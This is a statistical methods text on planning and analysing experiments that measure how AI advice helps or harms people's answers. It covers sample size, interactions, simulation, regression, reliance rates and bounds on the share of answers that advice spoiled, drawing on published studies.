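An experiment needs fewer people if each of them answers some questions with advice and others without it, because differences in ability then largely cancel out. *Chapter 4 Repeated Measures ANOVA*, part of a guide to power analysis, gives the relation:

people needed when each is tested both ways = total needed in separate groups × (1 − correlation) ÷ 2

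The correlation in the formula is between a person's scores in the two conditions. Even if it is zero, testing each person in both conditions halves the number of people needed, because each one provides two scores. But each person also answers twice as many questions, so the formula makes the design look more efficient than it is.

A fairer comparison keeps the number of questions per person the same. In the example with 48 distinct items, two separate groups need 304 people in total, each answering six AI-wrong items. If everyone answered three of the six with advice and three without, about 183 people would be enough, assuming the advice affects everyone about equally. Testing people both ways doesn't reduce the variation between questions, so the study would still need the same number of distinct items.

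The other 120 or so people are needed to form a control group that has never used the AI, so that the AI cannot have changed their answers. Recruiting them is probably worthwhile when participants are cheap to find online, but clinicians are harder to recruit. In the sepsis experiment, each clinician judged four cases, three with advice and one, chosen at random, without it. Every clinician therefore made one unaided decision, but many made it after seeing the AI's advice on other patients.

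### Comparing one effect with another

Researchers often want to know whether something changes the number of induced errors. For example, a reminder to double-check might protect people from wrong advice. It might also make people without the AI more careful, so the experiment needs four groups: AI only, reminder only, both, and neither.

Suppose that wrong advice causes 12.5 points of error without the reminder and 7.5 with it. The average, or main effect, is ten points. The five-point difference is an interaction, which is much harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains the figure in its title as follows:

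1. The main effect compares everyone who had AI with everyone who did not. The interaction is the difference between two such comparisons, each based on half of the people.
2. Halving the sample doubles the squared standard error of each comparison, and subtracting one from the other adds their squared errors together. The squared standard error is therefore four times as large as for the main effect, and the standard error twice as large.
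3. The interaction is also half the size of the main effect, so it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error.
4. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so making up a factor of four takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

If each person answers three AI-wrong items and r is 0.1, a study could detect the main effect with about 308 people in total. Detecting the interaction would take about 4,900, before allowing for variation between questions. With 308 people, the interaction would have about a 10% chance of reaching significance. A significant result would also be misleading, because only a large overestimate can pass the threshold. In Gelman's simulation, significant estimates were on average more than three times too large, so a true difference of five points would appear as about 17.

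The factor of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the main effect. If the reminder cut induced errors from 15 points to 5, the factor would be four. If it cut them from 20 to zero, the interaction would take no more people than the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 cases by whether the second factor weakens, removes or reverses the effect, and by how large the effect is to begin with. Gelman chose a half because he was thinking of treatments that work on everyone but somewhat better on some people. A mild reminder probably has a modest effect of this kind.

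If the warning is part of the advice, such as a label on each answer saying that the AI can be wrong, the researcher needs only two assisted groups, one with the label and one without. Unaided accuracy cancels out of this comparison, as it does for any two displays of the same advice. Detecting the same five-point difference would take about 1,250 people instead of 4,900.

This shortcut does not work when the change also affects unaided accuracy, as bonuses and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third study. In that study, wrong advice induced seven points more error with bonuses and feedback than without them. Based on the published standard errors, this difference has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is unclear from the study whether induced errors rose or fell. With 450 people, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 15 points or more.

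About three-quarters of the squared standard error comes from the unaided answers, because each person gave only one unaided answer but six with the chatbot. Asking each person for two or three unaided answers would have made this comparison more precise without recruiting more people.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Sample-size formulas are hard to use when people answer different numbers of questions, or when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A researcher can instead simulate data many times and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. *Power Analyses*, a workshop for users of the statistical language R, works through examples with samples of both people and items. The steps for an experiment with an unaided group are as follows.

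1. Set the number of people in each group and decide which questions each person will answer.
2. Give each invented person an ability, and give each question a difficulty and its own effect of advice. Draw these at random, with spreads that match the assumed r and t.
3. Work out each person's chance of answering each question correctly, and draw a right or wrong answer with that chance.
4. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real data, and record the estimate, its margin of error and whether it is significant.
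5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, accurate to within two or three percentage points.
6. Set the average effect to zero, keep the variation between questions, and run everything again. About 5% of the results should be significant. If many more are, the analysis is ignoring something, most likely the questions.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a simulation to plan an experiment on how the confidence and detail of an AI's answers influence people. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, but replaced the pilot's estimates of the main effects with the values they wanted to be able to detect, which is sensible because a pilot that small measures effects badly. In simulated experiments with 100 to 500 people, 300 gave more than 80% power to detect both the main effects and the interaction between confidence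 and detail. But the researchers assumed the interaction was as large as one of the main effects. If it were half that size, 300 people would probably be far too few.

It is therefore worth repeating the simulation with less favourable guesses. In the example with 48 distinct items and six per person, increasing r from 0.1 to 0.4 and t from 0.15 to 0.20 raises the number of people needed per group from about 152 to about 556.

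## Analysing the answers

The simplest analysis uses a table with one row per item, showing the share of correct answers in each group and the difference between them. The average difference over the AI-wrong items gives the induced errors, and the average over the AI-right items gives the corrected errors. The table below uses invented data for six AI-wrong items, each answered by 100 people in each group.

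| AI-wrong item | Unaided | Assisted | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 3 | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 5 | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| 6 | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Average | 55% | 40% | 15 points |

The advice made no difference on item 4 and lowered performance by 35 points on item 3, so the average depends heavily on which items the experiment included. The six differences have a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Dividing this by the square root of six gives a standard error of 5.0 points.

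This figure misses one source of chance. If the unaided group happens to contain more able people, its accuracy rises on all six items together, which shifts the average but not the spread. The researcher should therefore also score each person on the six items and compare the two groups' scores in the ordinary way. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error by this method is about 3.5 points. The two combine as follows:

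squared standard error = (by item)² + (by person)² − (by answer)²

The last term is the standard error from treating all 1,200 answers as independent, about 2.9 points here. It is subtracted because both of the other terms include the random variation in single answers, which would otherwise be counted twice. The resulting standard error is 5.4 points. With only six items, a 95% margin is 2.57 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, so the estimate is 15 points, give or take 14. An analysis by person alone would have given a margin of 7 points.

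Marcoccia and colleagues gave each participant one score over the six film questions and compared the groups' scores. Their margins of error therefore account for testing other people on the same six questions, but not for using other questions.

Some results, such as the break-even accuracy, combine both types of item. For these, the researcher can have a computer draw people at random from each group and items at random from each type, with replacement, then recalculate the result, repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values gives the margin of error. Drawing both people and items tends to make the margin slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

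### The same calculation as a regression

A regression can produce the same two estimates, and it copes better when people answer different numbers of items. Its basic form is:

correct = β₀ + β₁ × assisted + β₂ × AI-right + β₃ × assisted × AI-right + person + item + error

"Assisted" is 1 for people who received advice and 0 for the others, and "AI-right" is 1 for items on which the advice is correct and 0 for the rest. The table uses the invented example from earlier, in which unaided people answered 70% of the AI-right items and 40% of the AI-wrong items correctly. Assisted people answered 85% and 30% correctly, respectively.

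| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Unaided accuracy on AI-wrong items | 40% |
| β₁ | Effect of advice on AI-wrong items (induced errors with a minus sign) | −10 points |
| β₂ | How much easier the AI-right items are for unaided people | 30 points |
| β₃ | Corrected errors plus induced errors | 25 points |
| β₁ + β₃ | Corrected errors | 15 points |

Two of these coefficients are easy to misread. β₁ is the effect of the AI on only the items it got wrong, not its overall effect. β₃, the interaction, would also be 25 points if right advice corrected 25 points of error and wrong advice did no harm. A significant interaction therefore shows that right and wrong advice had different effects, but not that wrong advice caused errors.

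The person and item terms are random effects. They allow some people to be more able and some items to be harder, without estimating a separate coefficient for each. The effect of the advice also needs to vary from item to item, or the model will treat the six differences in the first table as six measurements of one number. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the full model is:

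correct ~ assisted * ai_right + (1 + ai_right | person) + (1 + assisted | item)

If the AI is wrong on only a few items, the software may estimate that the effect does not vary at all and report a margin of error that is far too small. Comparing the regression with the simple table helps catch this error.

When the researcher chooses at random whether each person sees right or wrong advice on a question, the same question can appear with either kind, so it can't be labelled as a right-advice or wrong-advice question. The model then compares three conditions (no AI, right advice and wrong advice), as Shaw and Nave did.

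Berger and colleagues fitted the same kind of interaction to their ten datasets. Their model includes terms for datasets and cases but none for individual people. In two of the datasets, only 10 and 11 endoscopists made the judgments, and each endoscopist judged 504 video clips. The published margins of error are therefore probably too narrow for a claim about endoscopists in general.

### Percentage points and log-odds

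Because an answer is either right or wrong, many researchers use logistic regression, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. It measures effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The same change in percentage points is a larger change in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

| Change in accuracy | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
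| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 70% to 80% | 10 | 0.54 |
| 85% to 95% | 10 | 1.21 |

Suppose right advice raises accuracy from 85% to 95%, and wrong advice lowers it from 60% to 50%. Both effects are 10 percentage points. A logistic regression would give coefficients of +1.21 and −0.41, and a reader might conclude that people respond three times as strongly to right advice as to wrong.

Random effects widen the gap between the two scales. Shaw and Nave report coefficients of +1.65 for right advice and −1.01 for wrong advice in their first study, but the accuracies for the same study differ by only +1.06 and −0.61 in log-odds. Both sets of numbers can be correct because the coefficients describe a given person on a given question, while the accuracies are averages over many kinds of people and questions.

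For example, suppose that one person working alone would answer correctly 10% of the time and another 90%, an average of 50%. Raising each person's log-odds of answering correctly by 1.65 takes the first to 37% and the second to 98%, an average of 67%. The log-odds of the average rise by only 0.72.

The coefficient of 1.65 corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.2, although people with right advice were only about one and a half times as likely to be correct as the unaided group. Researchers who use logistic regression should convert its results into percentages, by predicting every answer with and without advice and averaging each set of predictions. They can also fit an ordinary linear regression, whose coefficients are already in percentage points, with standard errors that allow for several answers coming from the same person or item.

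### An example with political headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that Berger and colleagues' dataset of political headlines comes from. In the experiment, 2,159 Americans saw the 40 headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

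Among those asked about belief, 241 saw only the headlines. Another 247 saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline (the forced condition), and 261 could click to see it (the optional condition). The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones.

Forced fact checks lowered discernment by an average of 4.5 points, but the effect was not significant (the 95% interval ran from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9). Because half of the headlines were true, accuracy fell by half as much, or about two points. The researchers then grouped the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict.

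| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief when people saw the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 points |
| False | False | 18 | not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 points |

The first significant result fits the definition of induced errors because ChatGPT wrongly called four true headlines false, and the share of people who believed them was 12.75 points lower. The second result is also harmful, but ChatGPT had expressed doubt about those two headlines instead of giving a wrong verdict. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two rows account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment (0.2 × 12.75 + 0.1 × 9.12).

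ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but this did not clearly reduce belief in them. The average effect was therefore not the result of a large benefit cancelling a large harm.

The two significant results are based on six headlines. The main tests compared participants' scores, so the intervals (a fall of 6.9 to 18.7 points and a rise of 1.7 to 16.4) indicate how other people would probably respond to the same headlines. If the effect varied between headlines with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margins of error for headlines in general would be at least 16 points for the group of four and 22 for the group of two, and both intervals would include zero. DeVerna and colleagues also ran regressions with standard errors that allow for repeated participants and headlines, but two headlines provide little information about such variation, whatever adjustment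 is used.

Even the grouping is slightly uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled ChatGPT's replies and used the majority label. They agreed well but not perfectly (0.79, where 1 is perfect), and moving one headline out of the group of four headlines would remove a quarter of that group's data.

The division by verdict was also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not predicted these results when they registered their plan. Each row still compares randomly assigned people on the same headlines, so the comparison is fair. But researchers who look at many subgroups may find some significant results by chance. DeVerna and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting for multiple comparisons, after which the p-values were below 0.001 for the mislabelled true headlines and 0.03 for the uncertain false ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*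 proposes a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which only the first result meets.

Another group saw fact checks written by people, and its discernment was 18 points higher than the control group's. But the researchers added this group at reviewers' request in 2024, a year after the others took part, so its comparison with the control group is not randomised. Its participants may also have had more chance to learn which stories were true.

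### Why people who chose to look are not a fair comparison

In the optional condition, the researchers also compared the answers of people who opened a fact check with those of people who did not. Where ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who opened the fact check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline. This difference is weak evidence that the fact checks increased belief, because forced fact checks on the same headlines produced no significant change in belief.

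DeVerna and colleagues say this comparison cannot identify causal effects, because participants chose which fact checks to see. They suggest some people had already made up their minds and opened the fact check to confirm what they believed or to see whether the AI was wrong.

The two sets of answers also came largely from different people. About half of the participants opened nearly every fact check, averaging 36.7 out of 40, while the rest averaged 7.5. The researchers weighted each person by the number of headlines they contributed, so the comparison is mostly between habitual users and people who rarely opened a fact check. If habitual users tend to believe headlines more in general, they will appear misled even by fact checks that have no effect.

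The optional condition allows a fair comparison between the control group and everyone who could open the fact checks. Discernment was 0.3 points lower among those who could open them, with an interval from 5.5 points lower to 5.0 points higher.

### From the effect of access to the effect of use

Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not gives the access effect, which medical researchers call the intention-to-treat effect. This is the effect an employer needs to know when deciding whether to provide a tool. Estimating the tool's effect when people use it requires another step.

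*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports both effects for a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. The agents who were given an AI assistant used its suggestions in only 21.5% of chats on average, and 17.9% of them never did. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) also reports two effects, for bargaining games in which people could consult an AI or ignore it. Its regression includes a term for each group of three negotiators because the results within a group depend on one another.

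The access effect is a weighted average:

access effect = share of trials with use × effect on those trials + share without use × effect on those trials

If merely having the tool available changes nothing, the second part is zero, and the effect of use is the access effect divided by the share of trials in which people used the tool. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot on 54.4% of the trials where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. Dividing the access effects of 25.2 and 14.3 points by these shares gives about 46 points of corrected errors and 27 points of induced errors per consulted trial. The margins of error grow proportionally, to roughly nine points either way.

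These figures apply only to trials on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and they may not hold if everyone had to read its answers. At Alibaba, for example, the agents who used the assistant most tended to be newer and to have lower customer ratings.

The effect of using the chatbot is also much smaller than the share of people who "followed" it. After consulting it, participants gave its answer on 92.7% of the trials where it was right and 79.8% of those where it was wrong. Many would have given the same answer alone, especially since the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones. For every 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer, the net loss was only about 27 correct answers.

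### Does availability alone change anything?

People who know they can consult a chatbot might think less hard even when they don't consult it, or might take more care because they expect to check their answer. Suppose that having the chatbot available lowered accuracy by five points on trials where people did not consult it. The effects of consulting it would then be about 51 points of corrected errors instead of 46, and 23 points of induced errors instead of 27.

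The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how people scored when they did not consult the chatbot. Giving the chatbot's right answer means answering correctly, so accuracy on consulted trials with right advice was about 92.7%. For overall accuracy to reach 71.0%, people must have scored about 45% on the trials where they did not consult it. This is almost exactly the unaided group's 45.8%, as expected if having the chatbot available had no effect on those trials. However, people probably skipped the chatbot on questions they found easier. If so, they should have scored above the unaided average, and having the chatbot available may have lowered their accuracy to that average.

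Shaw and Nave's later studies allow a more direct comparison, though it has the same weakness. They classified people who consulted the chatbot once or never as "Independents" and compared their answers with those given when no chatbot was available. In the third study, Independents scored 44.7% without bonuses and feedback and 64.6% with them. Scores were similar on the one question each participant answered without the chatbot, at 42.4% and 64.2%.

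In the second study, when people had unlimited time, the odds ratio between Independents and answers without a chatbot was 1.30, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.03. That interval is wide enough that there could be a difference of several points in either direction. Independents also chose not to use the chatbot, and although they did about as well as other participants on a short intelligence test, they reported enjoying effortful thinking more. If that made them better at the puzzles, having a chatbot available may have lowered their scores somewhat even if those scores equalled the scores without one.

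Marcoccia and colleagues write that "merely having access" to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know". But the people with access nearly always used the AI, so this is weak evidence that availability alone matters. In Study 3, participants without money at stake requested advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. Even if all their abstentions fell on the questions where they did not ask, they abstained on at most about 16% of those, compared with 32% of all questions in the unaided group. Availability may have discouraged abstention, or people may have skipped the AI when they knew the answer.

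A third randomly assigned group could settle this. Its members would see the same chat window, but the chatbot would decline to answer the experiment's questions. Any difference between this group and the unaided group would come from having the chatbot there, including the time people spent trying to use it.

How researchers define use also matters. *Generative AI in Action* counts an agent as having used the assistant only if the agent adopted at least part of a suggestion. An agent who rejected a suggestion but wrote a better reply because of it would count as a non-user. Dividing the overall effect by the adoption rate would then credit all of it to adopted suggestions, overstating their effect. Counting every suggestion an agent opened as use would make it more plausible that the assistant affects only users.

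### Inferring how often people accept advice

Researchers also want to know how often people who disagree with an AI switch to its answer. They can count these cases if they ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. Berger and colleagues instead infer the rate from separate groups, by dividing the shift towards the AI's answer by the share of unaided people whose answer differed from the AI's. The table shows this calculation for one item the AI gets right and one it gets wrong, each with two possible answers.

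| | AI-right item | AI-wrong item |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people who give the AI's answer | 60% | 30% |
| Assisted people who give the AI's answer | 76% | 44% |
| Shift towards the AI | 16 points | 14 points |
| Unaided people who disagree with the AI | 40% | 70% |
| Inferred reliance rate | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% |

When an item has only two possible answers, these reliance rates equal the net shares of errors removed and successes lost. When it has more than two, some people working without the AI give a wrong answer that differs from the AI's wrong answer. The reliance rate on an AI-wrong item must count these people because they could still switch to the AI's answer, even though their accuracy cannot fall.

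Berger and colleagues summarise the two rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The signal here is correct advice. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84. Two measures follow:

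d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)] = −½ × (−0.25 − 0.84) = 0.55

d′ measures how well people distinguish right from wrong advice, and is zero if they accept both equally often. The measure c describes their general willingness to accept advice. It is zero if they lean neither way and positive if they tend to reject advice, as they do here.

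A positive d′ does not prove that people examined the advice. People who disagree with right advice started with a wrong answer, while those who disagree with wrong advice started with the right one. If people are more confident when they are right, they will reject wrong advice more often than right advice, even without judging its quality.

### Weaknesses of the inferred rates

Averaging the rates across cases, as Berger and colleagues do, gives every case equal weight, however few people disagreed with the AI. Suppose that 4% of unaided people disagree with the AI on one case and advice raises agreement by two percentage points, while 60% disagree on another and advice raises agreement by 12 points. Dividing each rise by the disagreement gives rates of 50% and 20%, which average 35%. Dividing the total rise by the total disagreement gives 22%, a better estimate of how often a person who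 disagrees with the AI will switch to its answer.

The problem is worse when few people judge each case. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, each review had only five unaided judgments. Suppose five assisted people also judge each review, half of each group agrees with the AI on average, and the advice has no effect. The true reliance rate is zero, but chance alone will produce apparent shifts in both directions.

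Averaging the case rates would give about −19%, because a negative rate becomes very large when few unaided people disagree with the advice. Counting negative rates as zero, as Berger and colleagues do, changes the average to about +19%. Even with 50 people per group, their rule would give a rate of about 7% for advice that changed nothing. Dividing the total shift by the total disagreement would give roughly zero in both examples.

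If every unaided person agreed with the AI on a case, counting that case as zero lowers the average. Such cases give no information about how people respond to disagreement, so it would be better to leave them out or to use the totals, in which they make little difference.

### What the pooled rates mean

Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it in 34% of cases. Those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and adopted the advice in 20%. The adoption rates of 34% and 20% correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The researchers conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and accept too little advice overall.

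This reluctance lowered people's accuracy because the AI was usually right. They disagreed with correct advice in 21% of all cases and with wrong advice in 13%. With the same d′ but no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, they would have accepted about 58% of the correct advice and 42% of the wrong advice. This would have raised their overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

The pooled rates, however, mix rates inferred from separate groups with direct counts. In the six datasets where the same people judged each case twice, the researchers counted how often someone who had disagreed with the AI gave its answer the second time. In the colonoscopy datasets, at least two weeks passed between the two judgments. An endoscopist who switched to the AI's answer for some other reason still counts as having adopted the advice, and the rate omits anyone who first agreed with the AI and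 later disagreed.

The adoption rates imply larger changes in accuracy than those calculated earlier. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so people disagreed with it on about 27% of the AI-right cases (21 ÷ 77). Adopting its answer in 34% of these disagreements would correct about 9 points of error, but the accuracy difference was only 5.5 points. On the AI-wrong cases, the same calculation gives about 11 points of induced errors, compared with a difference of 5.3 points.

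Changes of mind unrelated to the advice and the rule about negative rates would both produce a mismatch in this direction, though differences in how the researchers averaged the data may also contribute. Net reliance rates calculated from the accuracy differences are about 20% for correct advice and 9% for wrong advice. With these rates, d′ would be about 0.5 and c about 1.1. People would then be about as poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice as Berger and colleagues' rates imply, and more reluctant to accept either.

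## What group averages cannot show about individuals

Reliance rates inferred from separate groups are net figures, so very different changes in people's answers can produce the same rate. For example, if 60% of people answer a question correctly without advice and 60% answer it correctly with advice, the advice may have changed nobody's answer or most people's.

| | Nobody changes | Most people change |
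|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with advice | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong alone, right with advice | 0% | 40% |
| Right alone, wrong with advice | 0% | 40% |
| Wrong alone, wrong with advice | 40% | 0% |
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Assisted accuracy | 60% | 60% |

An experiment with separate groups would give the same results in both populations, even with a million people in each group. The unaided group shows how many people are right alone, and the assisted group shows how many are right with advice. No participant shows both, so the data never reveal which row anyone belongs to. (Asking for a first answer does show individual switches, at the risk of changing how people use the advice.)

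Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown each version of a page click. The new version may affect nobody, or it may lead half of the users to click and stop the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that one can determine the share harmed from data only in extreme cases, where people with the same recorded characteristics all respond alike to at least one of the versions. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, likewise point out that in medicine even a perfect randomised trial cannot show what share of patients benefits without strong assumptions that nobody can test.

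### The range that the averages allow

Group averages do limit how large or small the changed-to-wrong and changed-to-right shares can be. The changed-to-wrong share is the share of answers that would be right alone and wrong with advice, and the changed-to-right share is the reverse. As in the sample-size formulas, p₀ is unaided accuracy and p₁ is assisted accuracy.

An answer that changes to wrong must be right alone, so these answers cannot exceed p₀. It must also be wrong with advice, so they cannot exceed 1 − p₁. And they must at least account for any net loss, p₀ − p₁, because changes to right can only offset that loss. The same reasoning works for changes to right:

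max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ changed-to-wrong share ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ changed-to-right share ≤ min(1 − p₀, p₁)

Every value within these limits fits the averages equally well. The changed-to-right share minus the changed-to-wrong share always equals p₁ − p₀, so knowing one share gives the other. In the example with 60% accuracy, the two shares are equal and can be anything from 0% to 40%. The two imagined populations are the extremes of that range.

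The table applies the limits to Shaw and Nave's first study.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without → with the chatbot | 45.8% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 31.5% |
| Net effect | 25.2 points corrected | 14.3 points induced |
| Changed-to-right share | 25.2% to 54.2% | 0% to 31.5% |
| Changed-to-wrong share | 0% to 29.0% | 14.3% to 45.8% |

Wrong advice may therefore have caused errors on anywhere from about a third to all of the questions people would have got right alone. Sampling error could also move each end of this range by several percentage points.

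The upper ends of these ranges are hard to believe given how participants used the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, Shaw and Nave's participants consulted it on 54.4% of trials and gave an answer different from the chatbot's on 7.3% of those, or 4.0% of all trials with right advice. If having a chatbot available never changes an answer unless the person consults it, right advice spoiled at most 4.0% of answers, rather than 29.0%, and rescued between 25.2% and 29.2%.

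The same reasoning narrows the range for wrong advice. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the trials where its advice was wrong, and they rejected its answer on 20.2% of the trials where they consulted it. They therefore consulted it and still answered correctly on at most 10.7% of all wrong-advice trials, which puts the changed-to-wrong share between 14.3% and 25.0%.

These ranges are too narrow if having the chatbot available made some people think less even when they did not consult it.

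### When the net figure is exact

Researchers often replace the range with a single value by assuming that right advice never makes a right answer wrong and wrong advice never makes a wrong answer right. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Corrected errors then equal the share of answers changed to right on items where the AI is right, and induced errors equal the share changed to wrong on items where the AI is wrong. Jun and Lee's formula for the persuasion rate requires a similar assumption.

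Exceptions are easy to imagine. Someone who distrusts chatbots might abandon a correct answer because the chatbot agrees with it. Someone who expects the chatbot to do the work might skim the question and then misread a correct reply. Conversely, an absurd answer might make people think again.

It is harder to say how common such reversals are. In Shaw and Nave's study, people who read right advice seldom gave an answer that differed from it, and some of those who did would have been wrong anyway. Right advice therefore probably turned few right answers into wrong ones there, at least among people who consulted the chatbot. It is less clear how often wrong advice led people to a right answer they would have missed alone, because people rejected wrong advice on a fifth of consultations and the published figures do not show how many of them would have been right without it.

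In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study a different kind of AI help, a system that gives people a shortlist of possible labels for an image and requires them to choose from it. They assume that anyone who can pick the right label from a long list could also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the system causes an error only when the person would have been right alone and the shortlist leaves out the right label. Researchers can count these cases using only answers that people gave without help.

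That count is a valid minimum even if the assumption fails, because people who cannot choose the right label will be wrong. Every system that removed any options spoiled some answers by this measure. The most accurate version of each system spoiled more than 1% of answers on the hardest images tested. The maximum does depend on the assumption, because a shortlist that contains the right label might still confuse someone who would have chosen it from the full list.

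Straitouri and colleagues call their assumption "natural, albeit unverifiable". They also try a weaker assumption, that people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the right label as with a longer one. This weaker assumption can be checked by experiment, but it gives only a range, often a wide one.

Suppose people working alone are right on 77% of images. On 3% of all images, they are right alone but the shortlist omits the answer. On another 2%, they are wrong alone and the shortlist also omits the answer. That leaves 21% on which they are wrong alone but the shortlist contains the answer. Under the weaker assumption, the system spoils between 3% and 24% of answers; under the stronger one, it spoils exactly 3%. A related paper, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), tests how well its methods work when the stronger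 assumption fails. Its experiment could not show how often that happened, so the researchers scrambled some of the data to create more violations.

### Luck as a source of reversals

The no-reversal assumption becomes even less plausible if answers depend partly on luck. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle alone and a 90% chance with correct advice. If luck on the two attempts is unrelated, there is a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.1) that this person would be right alone and wrong with advice, even though the advice improves their chances overall.

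Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that ruling out such reversals requires extreme probabilities. For every person and question, either the person must have no chance of being right alone or right advice must guarantee success. They suggest assuming only that a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good result. For right advice in a randomised experiment, their result can be written as:

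changed-to-wrong share ≤ p₀(1 − p₁) ÷ (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

If we assume that right advice never lowers anyone's chance of being right, the maximum share of answers it can have turned from right to wrong in Shaw and Nave's study falls from 29.0% to 17.8%. If we also assume that wrong advice never raises anyone's chance of being right, the maximum for wrong advice falls from 45.8% to 34.2%. Group averages can contradict these assumptions, for example if accuracy on a question falls with right advice, but they cannot confirm them for every person.

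### Looking at each question separately

Researchers can also narrow the range without assuming anything about how people respond to advice. Kallus calculates the limits separately for groups of people with the same recorded characteristics and then averages them. The same method works for questions. If an experiment has two questions on which the AI is wrong, and everyone answers both, researchers can calculate the limits for each question and then average them.

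| | Unaided | Assisted | Changed-to-right share | Changed-to-wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 90% | 50% | 0% to 10% | 40% to 50% |
| Item 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% to 30% | 0% to 10% |
| Average of the two ranges | | | 10% to 20% | 20% to 30% |
| Range from the pooled accuracies | 50% | 40% | 0% to 40% | 10% to 50% |

The pooled net loss of ten points leaves out some of the harm on item 1, because a gain in accuracy on item 2 offset it. Pooling also hides that few people could change from right to wrong on item 2, since only 10% were right without advice. Analyzing the items separately narrows the range from 40 points to 10. It also shows that at least 10% of answers were right with the wrong advice but would have been wrong without it, so the no-reversal assumption is false in this example.

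For a single item, the width of the range equals the smallest of four shares: right alone, wrong alone, right with advice, and wrong with advice. The range is therefore narrow if nearly everyone in at least one group is right, or nearly everyone is wrong. Items of middling difficulty leave a much wider range. On the six invented items used earlier, average accuracy fell from 55% alone to 40% with advice. The pooled range for the changed-to-wrong share is 15% to 55%, and analyzing the items separately narrows it only to 15% to 52%.

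Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that dividing the data more finely never widens the true range, and that four groups are enough to make it as narrow as the recorded information allows. For questions, this means sorting them by which of the four shares is largest. For example, a question that 90% of people get right alone goes into one group, and a question that 90% get wrong with advice goes into another.

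Liang and Wu show that ranges estimated from a limited sample are, on average, narrower than the true ranges. In the extreme case, one unaided person and one assisted person answer each question. Each group's accuracy on a question is then 0% or 100%, so every range has zero width. The calculation would give a single exact figure for the changed-to-wrong share, even though the data do not establish one.

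Liang and Wu avoid part of this problem by using one set of data to form the groups and another to estimate accuracy within them. A researcher without pilot data can split the sample in two and use each part to form the groups for the other. When each question has only a few dozen answers, four groups formed this way are safer than a separate range for every question.

### What skill and other traits add

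Participants' traits can narrow the range in the same way. In the earlier example, 60% of people answer the question correctly with or without advice. Suppose half of the participants are experts, whose accuracy falls from 95% to 75% with the advice, and half are novices, whose accuracy rises from 25% to 45%. The changed-to-wrong share is then between 20% and 25% among experts and between 0% and 25% among novices, so it is between 10% and 25% overall. The advice must therefore have changed some answers, although the overall averages alone allowed for it having changed none.

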